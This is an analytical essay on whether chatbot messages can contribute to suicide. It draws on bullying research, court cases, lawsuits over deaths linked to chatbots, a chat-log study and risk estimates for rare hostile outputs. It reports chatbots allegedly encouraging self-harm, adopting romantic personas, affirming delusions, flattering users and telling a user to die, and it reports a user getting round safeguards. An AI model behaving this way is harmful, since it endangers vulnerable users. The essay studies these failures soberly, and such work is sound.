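Most of the studies in the review by John and colleagues questioned people only once. Depressed teenagers may attract more bullies, or notice and remember more abuse, and an unhappy home could lead to both bullying and suicidal thoughts. In *Cyberbullying victimization and suicidal ideation among in-school adolescents in three countries*, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts was 3.13 before adjustment and just under 2 after adjusting for demographics, health and behaviour, so those factors accounted for about half of the excess odds.

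Offline bullying is another possible explanation, because many victims of cyberbullying experience both, but it does not seem to explain the whole link. *Association of Cyberbullying Experiences and Perpetration With Suicidality in Early Adolescence* (Arnon, Brunstein Klomek and colleagues, 2022) found that the link remained among 10,414 American children aged 10 to 13 after adjusting for offline aggression. When John and colleagues kept only studies that separated the two kinds of bullying or adjusted for the offline kind, the odds ratio for self-harm rose to 3.09, though this figure comes from just five studies.

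Studies that follow people over time at least show whether the bullying came first. *The longitudinal course of childhood bullying victimization*, a review of such studies, found seven on cyberbullying alone. In the five that reported odds ratios, the adjusted ratios ranged from 0.87 (no detectable effect) to 2.42.

Comparing identical twins is a stricter test because they share their genes and, usually, their home. *Do natural experiments have an important future* describes an American study of 145 identical pairs in which only one twin had been bullied in childhood. The study found a link between bullying and suicidal ideation in young adulthood that genes could not explain. *Adolescent Victimization and Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors* counted how many types of victimisation each twin had experienced, so it covers much more than online abuse. Within identical pairs, the twin who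 had experienced more types was at greater risk of suicidal ideation and self-harm, but not of suicide attempts.

Twins can still differ in temperament or illness, so this design cannot prove causation, but it makes it likely that victimisation causes some suicidal ideation and self-harm. The effect is probably smaller than the unadjusted odds ratios suggest. The result for suicide attempts may reflect how rare they are. It would also fit the interpersonal theory's distinction between the desire for suicide and the capability to attempt it.

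### Michelle Carter and Conrad Roy

Surveys contain little detail about what the abusers wrote or how their victims knew them. Court records contain much more, but only for the few cases that prosecutors bring.

Conrad Roy was 18 when he died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17. According to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), they had met in 2012 and rarely saw each other, but kept in touch by text and phone. Roy had attempted suicide several times and had always stopped or sought rescue. At first Carter urged him to get professional help, and in early June 2014 she asked him to join her at a hospital where she planned to get treatment herself. After he refused, she helped him plan his death, told him that his family would get over it, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to go through with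 it.

On 12 July Roy began an attempt, then stopped and moved out of danger. Carter later texted a friend that Roy had been scared and that she had told him over the phone to resume. He did, and she did not call for help.

The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts can mean causing a death by reckless conduct. He found that her texts between 30 June and 12 July were reckless but did not cause the death, because Roy was still acting on his own plans. When Roy stopped the attempt, he broke what the judge called a "chain of self-causation". The judge concluded that Carter then caused the death by telling Roy to resume and failing to get help. The higher court upheld the conviction, reasoning that she had overpowered Roy's will. It rejected her free speech defence because the US Constitution does not protect speech integral to a crime. It also distinguished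 her conduct from general discussion of suicide and from conversations with terminally ill adults about the end of life.

Verdict's *When Should Encouraging Suicide Be a Crime?* (2017) sets out the objection to Carter's conviction that Roy made the final decision himself, so the full responsibility was arguably his. Roy had abandoned every earlier attempt, so he might well have survived this one too, although Carter told her friend that he would have tried again the next day.

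The judge ruled that Roy's death was caused by what happened in the last minutes and not by the weeks of texts before, which seems to support the idea that a single message can kill. However, the final instruction came from Roy's closest confidant, after about two weeks of intense pressure, while he was in the middle of an attempt. The same words from a stranger on an ordinary day would probably have had far less force. The court itself relied on the earlier texts as evidence of how well Carter understood Roy's fears.

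### William Melchert-Dinkel

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, posed as a caring young nurse who was suicidal and answered messages that strangers had posted on websites about suicide. The Minnesota Supreme Court, in *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), describes how he won their trust, encouraged them to die and falsely claimed that he would also end his life.

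Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old from Coventry, had been physically and mentally ill for years. Melchert-Dinkel first wrote to him on 1 July 2005. On 23 July Drybrough replied that he was scared and still hoped things might change. He died four days later. Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Ottawa, first heard from Melchert-Dinkel on 6 March 2008 and disappeared on the night of 9 March. Melchert-Dinkel gained the trust of both within days without meeting them.

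Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide. The state's Supreme Court struck out "advises" and "encourages" because they violated free speech. The free speech exceptions for incitement and for speech integral to a crime did not apply, because suicide was not a crime in any of the places involved. The court upheld the ban on assisting because it covers only speech or conduct that gives a particular person what they need to die, which the court considered a direct enough causal link to the suicide.

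The trial court then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and of attempting to assist Kajouji's. In 2015 the Minnesota Court of Appeals, in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel*, upheld the first conviction because he had given Drybrough specific instructions. It held that his help did not have to be the only or immediate cause of the suicide, so the conviction stood despite the four-day gap and similar advice from someone else. The court reversed the second conviction because he had given Kajouji encouragement and comfort but not detailed instructions.

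The courts in Massachusetts and Minnesota applied different laws, but neither treated encouragement alone as enough to convict. The Massachusetts court relied on coercion that overpowered a person's will, and the Minnesota court on practical help. Kajouji's contact with Melchert-Dinkel lasted four days, by far the shortest of the three relationships. Influence is also least clear in her case, because she kept to her own plan despite his attempts to change it.

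All three people were suicidal before anyone urged them to die, and their cases reached court because they died. Nobody has counted how many people receive such messages and survive, so the cases can show how words might contribute to a death but not how often they do.

### An offence that needs no injury

Section 184 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 31 January 2024, makes it an offence to encourage or assist serious self-harm, whether or not anyone goes on to self-harm. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant did something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm, and intended it to do so. One electronic message can be enough, and threats and pressure count as encouragement. The sender need not have a particular reader in mind. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

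*A Legal First Under the Online Safety Act*, an article by the law firm Olliers, identifies Tyler Webb as the first person charged under the Act's section on encouraging serious self-harm. He had used the messaging app Telegram to encourage a vulnerable woman to harm herself and attempt suicide. He pleaded guilty to this offence and to encouraging suicide, and a court sentenced him in July 2025. According to *Encouraging or assisting serious self-harm*, an article in Today's Family Lawyer, the government also decided to make encouraging serious self-harm a "priority offence", which requires technology companies to prevent such content from appearing.

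The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaces section 184, although the new provisions had not taken effect by August 2026. They go further by covering an act that could not have encouraged anyone, if it could have done so had the facts been as the sender believed. This would presumably cover someone who urged self-harm in a message to a police officer they believed was a vulnerable teenager.

A chatbot could hardly commit this offence, because it is not a legal person, and a company that tried to prevent such messages did not intend them. But the reasoning behind the offence also applies to chatbots, because a sender controls what a message says but not the state of the person who reads it. The Gemini message would have been the same if its reader had been in crisis, which is a reason to judge it by the harm it could do. A company can also assess that potential harm as soon as it discovers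 a message, while it may never learn what happened to the reader.

"Capable" is a low standard, since almost any cruel sentence could encourage somebody. Criminal law narrows it by requiring intent. Applying that requirement is contentious enough that an amendment in the House of Lords, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made ministers consult charities, clinicians and lawyers before issuing guidance. A company that grades a chatbot's replies has no intent to examine, so it needs other ways to identify the more dangerous ones.

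### What made the abuse more dangerous

Four features recur in the cases and research where the harm was grave.

| Feature | Where it appeared | Can an isolated chatbot message have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Carter's weeks of texts, Melchert-Dinkel's series of messages, and bullying as researchers define it | No, though the user may reread the message many times |
| A trusted or feared sender | Roy's girlfriend, a supposed nurse and friend, or a bully the victim cannot escape | Sometimes, if the user relies on the chatbot for company or advice |
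| Knowledge of the victim's state | Carter and Melchert-Dinkel both knew that the other person was suicidal | Only if the user has disclosed it, though a message can match a user's fears by accident |
| Pressure at the moment of action | Carter's instruction during Roy's attempt | Yes, but only if the user is in an acute crisis when the message arrives |

The evidence for these features is uneven. Surveys that compare lighter with heavier abuse provide some support for the importance of repetition. The importance of fear rests mostly on the definition of bullying, because none of the seven longitudinal studies of cyberbullying measured whether the bully had power over the victim. The evidence for the other two features comes from a handful of prosecutions in which they occurred together, so nobody can separate their effects.

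None of these features was strong in the Gemini message. Copilot's reply to Colin Fraser's question about ending his life is more worrying, because if someone in a real crisis had asked a chatbot they trusted the same question, a single hostile reply could have had every feature except repetition.

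## Do the deaths linked to chatbots trace to one message?

Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths, alleging that a chatbot acted much as Michelle Carter did. Most of what is known about the conversations comes from the families' complaints, which quote only selected parts, and no trial appears to have tested the allegations yet.

### Four deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent about ten months on Character.AI, where chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges in her complaint that he formed a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and told it about his suicidal thoughts. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her claim that the company's chatbots posed as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an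 adult lover".

Character.AI and Google, which Garcia also sued, argued among other things that the chatbots' output was protected speech. A judge let the case proceed in May 2025. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that the companies and Character.AI's two founders agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four others. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, so a jury will probably never decide what part the chatbot played.

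Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. According to his parents' complaint, he started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. His parents allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, kept discussing suicide with him after he disclosed suicidal thoughts, and discouraged him from letting his family find out. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, denied causing his death. It said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had violated the company's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

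The Raines' lawsuit is now part of a coordinated group in San Francisco, which grew from about a dozen cases in early 2026 to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The stricter rules of product liability would not apply to a service.

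Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died in October 2025, about two months after he began using Gemini. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) summarises the complaint his father filed in March 2026, which alleges that Gemini took on a romantic persona he had not asked for, called him its "husband" and sent him on armed missions to free it. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint also alleges that Gemini convinced him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. He repeatedly voiced doubts about dying and worried about his family, but Gemini allegedly told him that he could join it by leaving his body behind.

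Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. It also said that "AI models are not perfect" (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). Google had not filed an answer in court by April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026), and no ruling has been reported since.

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died in February 2025. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that Sophie had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has written that Sophie confided in the chatbot for months and that its replies were supportive and often recommended professional help. Reiley complained that it made it easier for Sophie to hide how ill she was, but did not accuse it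 of killing her. The family does not appear to have sued OpenAI.

### Friendly replies

None of these accounts centres on a sudden insult. Setzer and Gavalas allegedly received declarations of love, while Raine and Rottenberg confided in a chatbot that replied patiently. Their families attribute the harm to attachment, agreement, secrecy or, in Gavalas's case, a delusion that the chatbot affirmed and enlarged. Gavalas's family accuses Gemini, the same chatbot that told Vidhay Reddy to die during a homework session, of being far too affectionate.

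A more recent case shows that these deaths do not always involve romance with the chatbot. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that conversations with ChatGPT had persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. According to The San Francisco Focal, the complaint alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. Mathias had disclosed suicidal thoughts about four weeks before he died.

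Survivors make similar claims. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drew him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

The complaints are not independent, however. The same lawyer, Jay Edelson, represents the Raine and Gavalas families. Eight American states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, but they used the same outside lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* found large identical passages in their complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Product liability also gives lawyers a reason to emphasise some facts over others. They have to show that something was wrong with the product, and encouraging intimacy with every user looks like a design decision. Garcia testified to the US Senate that companies had designed chatbots to "love bomb"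 users (Garcia, 2025). A company could more easily dismiss a single bizarre insult as a malfunction, so lawyers may be less interested in such a case.

The companies' replies do not necessarily contradict the complaints, because a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line one day and encourage their despair the next. The complaints also do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), and Gavalas was going through a divorce.

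### Chat logs from 19 people

Complete logs are better evidence than excerpts in a complaint. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026, uses logs from 19 people, obtained in two main ways. Some people answered a survey, advertised online and by word of mouth, for those who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some of the participants. The researchers discarded logs that were not in English, could not be processed, or contained no sign of delusion.

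The remaining logs held 391,562 messages, 31% of them from one person's conversations. The researchers read samples and listed 53 features to look for, then cut the list to 28. These included whether a user expressed suicidal thoughts and whether the chatbot claimed to be conscious. There were too many messages to code by hand, so a language model scored each one from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each feature, taking the three preceding messages into account. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match, but features involving harm required at least 9.

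The researchers compared the model's coding of 560 test items with their own. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of the items, but the raters rejected 116 of the 299 matches it reported. Two researchers therefore checked every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81. They did not check all of the chatbots' replies in this way.

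The researchers found that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of those 69 messages, or about seven. They counted any such reply within the next three messages. If the 69 were a random sample of independent disclosures, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5% to 20%. The real uncertainty is greater because several of the disclosures may have come from the same person.

They were also nothing like a random sample. People joined the study because a chatbot had harmed them, and harmful replies are presumably more common in their logs than in other people's. The effect of this can be enormous. Suppose that in ordinary use a chatbot encourages self-harm after 1 in 1,000 suicidal disclosures, and that those disclosures are 100 times as likely as others to end up in the study. The rate in the study would then be

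(0.001 × 100) ÷ (0.001 × 100 + 0.999) ≈ 9%.

This calculation shows that a much rarer failure could produce a rate close to the published one. Both inputs are invented, so it does not show that the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Also, most of the messages the researchers could link to a particular model came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the company has since changed its safeguards.

The study is more useful as a description of harmful conversations than as an estimate of how common they are. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or endorsed the user's ideas. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while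 still in conversation with a chatbot.

These logs are also some, though not strong, evidence against sudden abuse as a common cause of such harm. The study reports no figure for hostility because none of its 28 features is an insult to the user. But the researchers chose the features after reading the logs, partly for how harmful and how common they were, so they would probably have included insults if they had seen them often. They could still have overlooked one cruel message among hundreds of thousands.

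### How affection and hostility differ

Both kinds of reply can endanger a vulnerable user, but they probably do so in different ways.

| | Affectionate or agreeable replies | An isolated hostile output |
|---|---|---|
| How the user is likely to take it | As support | As an attack or a malfunction |
| What happens to the conversation | It tends to continue | The user may well leave |
| Contact with other people | The chatbot may replace it | The user may tell someone, or withdraw in shame |
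| How one reply looks by itself | Often harmless | Plainly abusive |

The log study offers some support for the second row. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. This is only a correlation, since people already attached to a chatbot would talk to it for longer anyway. But a long conversation gives a chatbot many opportunities to reinforce a belief, and users have a reason to stop reading when it insults them.

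The last row shows why warmth can be hard to recognise as dangerous. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of isolated replies miss harm that accumulates over a conversation. Such tests can catch a single hostile reply, because anyone who reads it can see what is wrong with it.

The two failures differ so much that it would be a mistake to count the four deaths as harm from abusive messages, or to conclude from them that abuse is safe.

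### Deaths that nobody would trace to a chatbot

Known cases are a biased sample because they include only deaths after which somebody found the conversation. Finding it can take months, even when the conversation itself lasted months. Rottenberg's parents discovered hers about five months after she died. Habib's family had no information for three months while Lebanese investigators examined his devices.

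A single message would be much harder to find. It might be in a conversation about homework or code that relatives would have no reason to open, or the user might have deleted it. There would have been no obsession with a chatbot for friends to notice. The death would look like the result of depression, debt or a broken relationship, and those might have been the main causes.

In an invented example, ten people die after sustained harmful exchanges with a chatbot and ten die after a single hostile message. If relatives or investigators connect half of the first ten deaths to the chatbot, the public hears of about five. If they have a 2% chance of connecting each of the other ten, the chance that the public hears of none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Deaths after a single hostile message could therefore have occurred even though none is well documented.

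The absence of a known death after a single abusive message is still some evidence. A message telling the reader to die is shocking, and a family that found one would understand it at once, whereas they might read past months of affectionate small talk. The Gemini message made world news even though its recipient suffered no harm beyond some bad days. If deaths after such messages were common, at least one would probably have surfaced by now, but a rare or occasional death could easily have been missed.

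Selection also distorts the evidence on long conversations. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and researchers who ask for accounts of harm don't receive their logs. Some cases would also occur by coincidence. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in September 2025. At roughly the worldwide suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of those users would die by suicide annually even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have confided in it. But the lawsuits rest on what the chatbots wrote, not merely on the person's use of one.

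### The last message and the isolated message

The outcome of a long exchange can still depend on its final message. Shortly before Setzer died, the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to return to it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. He replied that he would "come home right now", Claims Journal reports. According to his mother's complaint, he died moments later.

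The timing, though striking, does not prove that the message was decisive, because anyone who dies during or soon after a conversation has received a last message, whatever it said. If Setzer had already made up his mind, a different reply might have changed nothing, but if he was undecided, a reply urging him to wake his mother might have saved him. Gavalas's reported doubts are stronger evidence that a reply could have mattered, since he was apparently still undecided in his last days. In the Carter case, too, Conrad Roy had stopped his attempt before Carter told him to resume.

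It is easy to confuse the effect of changing only the chatbot's final reply with the effect of replacing the entire relationship with ordinary chatbot use. The lawsuits mostly concern the second, because they challenge how companies designed their products. If the last message was decisive, changing it alone would have made a large difference to the risk, but only because months of earlier messages had brought the user to a point where one more could matter.

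The effect of the invitation to come home depended on what "home" had come to mean between Setzer and the chatbot. The invitation contains no insult or mention of death, and it would have meant nothing to him if an unfamiliar chatbot had sent it on his first day using it. The same words can therefore be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. An isolated hostile message has no such history, so any harm it does must come from what it says and what the reader already believes or fears.

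None of these deaths illustrates the case between the two, in which a chatbot sends one hostile message to a user who has relied on it for months in ordinary, helpful conversations. The message would still be isolated, but the user's trust would give it some of the weight of a last message.

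## How large is the risk from isolated hostile messages?

The deaths linked to chatbots followed long relationships, so they give no figure for isolated hostile messages. A rough estimate can come from multiplying four quantities:

added suicide attempts a year = messages sent in a year × chance that a reply is hostile × share of recipients who are vulnerable × added chance that a vulnerable recipient attempts suicide.

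This estimate uses ChatGPT because OpenAI has published figures on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. None of the four clear cases of unprompted abuse involved ChatGPT, so the estimate describes the risk if a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT had this fault, not ChatGPT's actual behavior.

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 17.5 billion a week, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. With just over 700 million weekly users, that is about 25 messages each. If every message gets one reply and one reply in 100 million is hostile, which is an assumed rate, users receive 175 hostile replies a week, or 9,100 a year.

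### How many recipients are vulnerable

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the best data on what users tell a chatbot. In a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

These percentages measure different things. If hostile replies occur at random, about five a year (0.05%) would respond to a message that shows suicidal ideation. About 14 a year (0.15%) would go to someone who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that week, though perhaps in another conversation. The second estimate holds only if these users send as many messages as everyone else.

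OpenAI describes both percentages as initial estimates and warns that small changes in method could alter them considerably. Even a low error rate can distort estimates of something so rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000, false alarms alone would amount to 0.05% of messages. The company's later reports, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), do not revise the estimates.

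Many vulnerable users never mention suicide to a chatbot, so surveys of the general population give a much higher figure. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, found that 13.9 million adults (5.3%) had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025. About 4.9 million (1.8%) made a plan, and 2.3 million (0.9%) attempted suicide. If we also assume that ChatGPT's users worldwide resemble American adults, about 482 of the 9,100 recipients would have had serious suicidal thoughts in the past year. That is about 100 times the number who would be writing about such thoughts when the hostile reply arrived.

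### From recipients to attempts

The last quantity, the added chance of an attempt, is the hardest to estimate. One possible relative risk is 1.13 over 28 days, based on the average rise in suicides after news of a celebrity's suicide. That figure is for deaths rather than attempts, so it is only a convenient starting point. The other value, a relative risk of 2, is invented. None of the evidence rules out the possibility that a hostile message has no effect on attempts, in which case the relative risk is 1 and the answer is zero.

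The table shows the calculation twice, first with round numbers and then with SAMHSA's figures. In the survey, the number of adults who attempted suicide was 16.5% of the number who seriously considered it. Multiplying a yearly chance by 28/365 gives the 28-day chance.

| Step | Round numbers | Survey figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies a year (assumed) | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| Share of recipients with serious suicidal thoughts in the past year | 5% | 5.3% |
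| Recipients in that group | 455 | 482 |
| Their yearly chance of an attempt | 10% | 16.5% |
| Attempts expected within 28 days without the message | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Added attempts a year if the relative risk is 1.13 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Added attempts a year if the relative risk is 2 | 3.5 | 6.1 |

A broader definition of "vulnerable" would not change this total, as long as the group still included everyone who attempts suicide. Multiplying the share of adults with serious thoughts of suicide by their chance of an attempt gives the share of all adults who attempt suicide, about 0.9%. A broader group would include more people, but their average risk would be proportionally lower.

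*The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) cites an estimate that suicide attempts outnumber deaths by 10 to 25 times. At that ratio, 6.1 added attempts a year would mean one added death every two to four years, and 0.8 would mean one every 13 to 31 years. At ordinary suicide rates, tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users die by suicide every year for other reasons, so national statistics could not reveal an increase this small.

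The total is small mainly because the estimate assumes that hostile replies are rare, so the risk to each recipient could still be large. The next table shows how much one such message adds to a recipient's chance of a suicide attempt. The first two rows use SAMHSA's figures, and the 5% in the third is invented.

| Recipient | Chance of an attempt within 28 days without the message | Added chance if the relative risk is 1.13 | Added chance if the relative risk is 2 |
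|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 0.07% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Adult with serious suicidal thoughts in the past year | 1.3% | 1 in 600 | 1 in 80 |
| Person in an acute crisis | 5% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 20 |

Even 1 in 600 is a serious risk to impose on someone who asked for help with homework. However, using the same relative risk in every row is a simplification. The research on contagion suggests that people who are already suicidal react more strongly than others. If so, the first row is too high and the last may be too low.

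### Estimating a very rare failure

Ordinary testing says little about whether one hostile reply in 100 million is a realistic rate. Suppose that a company checks *n* replies and finds none that are hostile. If the true rate is *h*, the chance of that clean result is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *h* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. A test that finds no hostile replies in 100,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 100,000, which would mean 525,000 hostile replies a week at ChatGPT's volume. Lowering the upper bound to one in 100 million would require testing 300 million replies and finding no hostile ones.

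ChatGPT produces 300 million replies in about three hours, so a company could learn more from real conversations than from tests if it could recognise the hostile replies. Software that mistook one harmless reply in a million for abuse would raise 17,500 false alarms a week, about 100 for every hostile reply at the assumed rate. People could check that many alarms, but they would not see abuse the software missed.

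News reports offer a rough check on the assumed rate, at which ChatGPT alone would send 25 hostile replies a day. If one recipient in 1,000 complained in a way that reached the press, there would be about nine known cases a year. Instead there are four clear cases in the 18 months from November 2024 to May 2026, all from other chatbots. The assumed rate may well be too high, although many hostile replies would be milder than the Gemini message and attract no attention.

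Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model would respond to that query with the behaviour in question. This gives more information from a small test than recording only whether a reply was bad. An ordinary test would usually find no bad replies to a query whose chance is one in a billion or to one whose chance is one in 1,000, but the second query is far more worrying.

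The method uses the ten highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest probability in a larger set of queries. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. In an invented example, the worst of 100 conversations has a 1 in 10¹² chance of producing abuse, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 12 to 10. If it shrinks by a sixth with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 8.3 for 10,000 conversations, 6.9 for 100,000 and 5.8 for a million. The worst of a million conversations would then have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of producing abuse, although no reply in the test was abusive.

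Jones and colleagues experimented with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also found that the overall chance of at least one bad reply can be high even when no single query is especially risky, because many tiny probabilities add up. The same could be true of hostile replies to homework questions.

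No one has tested the method on abuse or at anything like ChatGPT's scale. Forecasting a week of ChatGPT messages from 1,000 test queries would require extrapolating by a factor of more than ten million, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000. They expect the method to work for larger deployments, but they assume that test queries resemble real ones. If abuse tends to appear only late in long, unusual conversations, a test of short questions could produce a confident forecast that is far too low.

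### What moves the answer

The estimate assumes that a hostile reply is equally likely in every conversation, but Copilot's replies to apparently distressed users in 2024 suggest it may be more likely when the user is distressed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, a chatbot might first recommend a suicide hotline but later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Such an answer isn't necessarily hostile, but it is a failure in the same kind of conversation. But companies train their models specifically to respond well to suicidal users, and OpenAI reports progress on this, so hostile replies could instead be rarer in their conversations.

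Suppose hostile replies are 100 times as likely after messages that show suicidal ideation. About 455 such messages a year would get a hostile reply, instead of five. If 5% of the people who wrote them would otherwise attempt suicide within 28 days, as in the table's invented crisis, and a hostile reply doubled that risk, there would be about 23 more attempts a year. But the total number of hostile replies would rise by only 5%, so a company that tracked only the total might not notice the problem.

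A faulty update could raise the rate of hostile replies for all users at once. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes updates in 2025 that made ChatGPT start acting like a friend and confidant. OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations users were having, partly because its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations. Those updates made ChatGPT too warm, but an update that made a chatbot hostile could reach just as many people. If one reply in 100,000 were hostile for three days, users would receive 75,000 hostile replies, about eight times the assumed total for a whole year.

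The volume of messages has probably grown too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* reports more than 1 billion weekly users since August 2026. If 1 billion users each sent 25 messages a week, they would send 25 billion in total.

Age matters because suicide attempts are more common among teenagers. SAMHSA (2025) found that 10.1% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 and 2.7% attempted it, three times the share among adults.

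The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the version with survey figures.

| Change | Added attempts a year if the relative risk is 1.13 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 6 |
| One reply in 10 billion is hostile | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| One reply in a million is hostile | 80 | 610 |
| Users send 25 billion messages a week | 1.1 | 9 |
| All recipients have the attempt rate of American teenagers | 2.5 | 19 |
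| Hostile replies are 100 times as likely after messages that show ideation | 3.8 | 29 |
| A faulty release makes one reply in 100,000 hostile for three days | 7.4 | 57 |

The rate of hostile replies affects the estimate far more than any other input in the table, and it has the least evidence behind it. Better surveys of suicidal thoughts would improve the estimate very little. A company could narrow the range considerably by measuring the rate of hostile replies in its own logs, without new psychological research.

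### Suicidal crises can be short

Spreading the risk evenly over 28 days is also a simplification, because the period just before an attempt can be very short. Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that no more than ten minutes had passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. For 74.4%, the attempt came within ten minutes of the decision.

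Other studies report somewhat longer times, but still usually hours at most. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes among people in India who had attempted suicide, and a quarter reported more than two hours. *When?*, from Harvard's Means Matter, summarises a 2001 study of people who nearly died in an attempt, in which 24% had decided less than five minutes beforehand and another 47% within the hour.

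All these figures come from survivors, who may misremember or play down how long they had thought about suicide. Deisenhammer and colleagues also found that patients with a longer suicidal process had a stronger intent to die, so crises that end in death may last longer than those in their study.

A short crisis can also follow years of suicidal thoughts. Two-thirds of the patients in Innsbruck had attempted suicide before. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, found that 66% of those with suicidal ideation had experienced it for more than a year. A ten-minute crisis is therefore weak evidence that a small provocation can lead someone with no such history to attempt suicide.

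If messages arrived at random, one would almost never coincide with a ten-minute crisis. Suppose that 0.9% of users attempt suicide once a year and that each attempt follows ten minutes of crisis. The chance that a given hostile reply arrives during the recipient's crisis is then

0.009 × 10 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 1 in 5.8 million,

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. With 9,100 hostile replies a year, this would happen about once in 640 years.

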